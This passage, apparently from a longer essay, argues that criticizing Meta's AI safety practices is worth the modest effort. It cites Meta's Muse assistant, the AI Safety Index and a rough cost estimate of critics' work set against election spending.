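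Customers are a newer audience for this criticism. Hindustan Times reports that Meta launched an assistant called Muse in September 2026, with paid plans at $20 and $100 a month, and that more than 10 million people had set up personal agents about six weeks later. They can stop using the assistant if it misbehaves, but they can't see whether Meta's tests would catch a rare, catastrophic fault.

Another problem with leaving Meta alone because it doesn't listen is that companies would then draw more criticism by responding to critics than by ignoring them. Critics can avoid this without devoting much effort to Meta. The AI Safety Index evaluates nine companies on the same questions, so including Meta takes relatively little extra work, and a company that improves can get a better grade.

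### How much effort went to Meta

Nobody has published a total for the effort spent criticizing Meta, but the known activities were small. Elmore's protests cost about $2,000 each, excluding her salary. The Llama 2 hackathon took its 17 participants at most 51 hours combined. Mowshowitz covered Meta in a newsletter about the whole industry, and the Center for AI Policy's reviews of Meta were a small part of its lobbying.

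As a rough guess, suppose the critics spent 15 working years on Meta between 2023 and 2026, at $150,000 a year. That comes to $2.25 million, less than 4 percent of what Public First spent on the midterms. If the guess is five times too low, the total is still less than a fifth of that spending. Moving all of the critics' effort into election campaigns would have made little difference to the campaigns.

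Spending alone may understate how much went into the criticism, because a few of the people involved had unusually valuable time. Russell and Bengio spent some of theirs arguing with LeCun, who didn't control Meta's releases. But this didn't stop them from reaching more powerful people, since both also testified before the Senate in July 2023.
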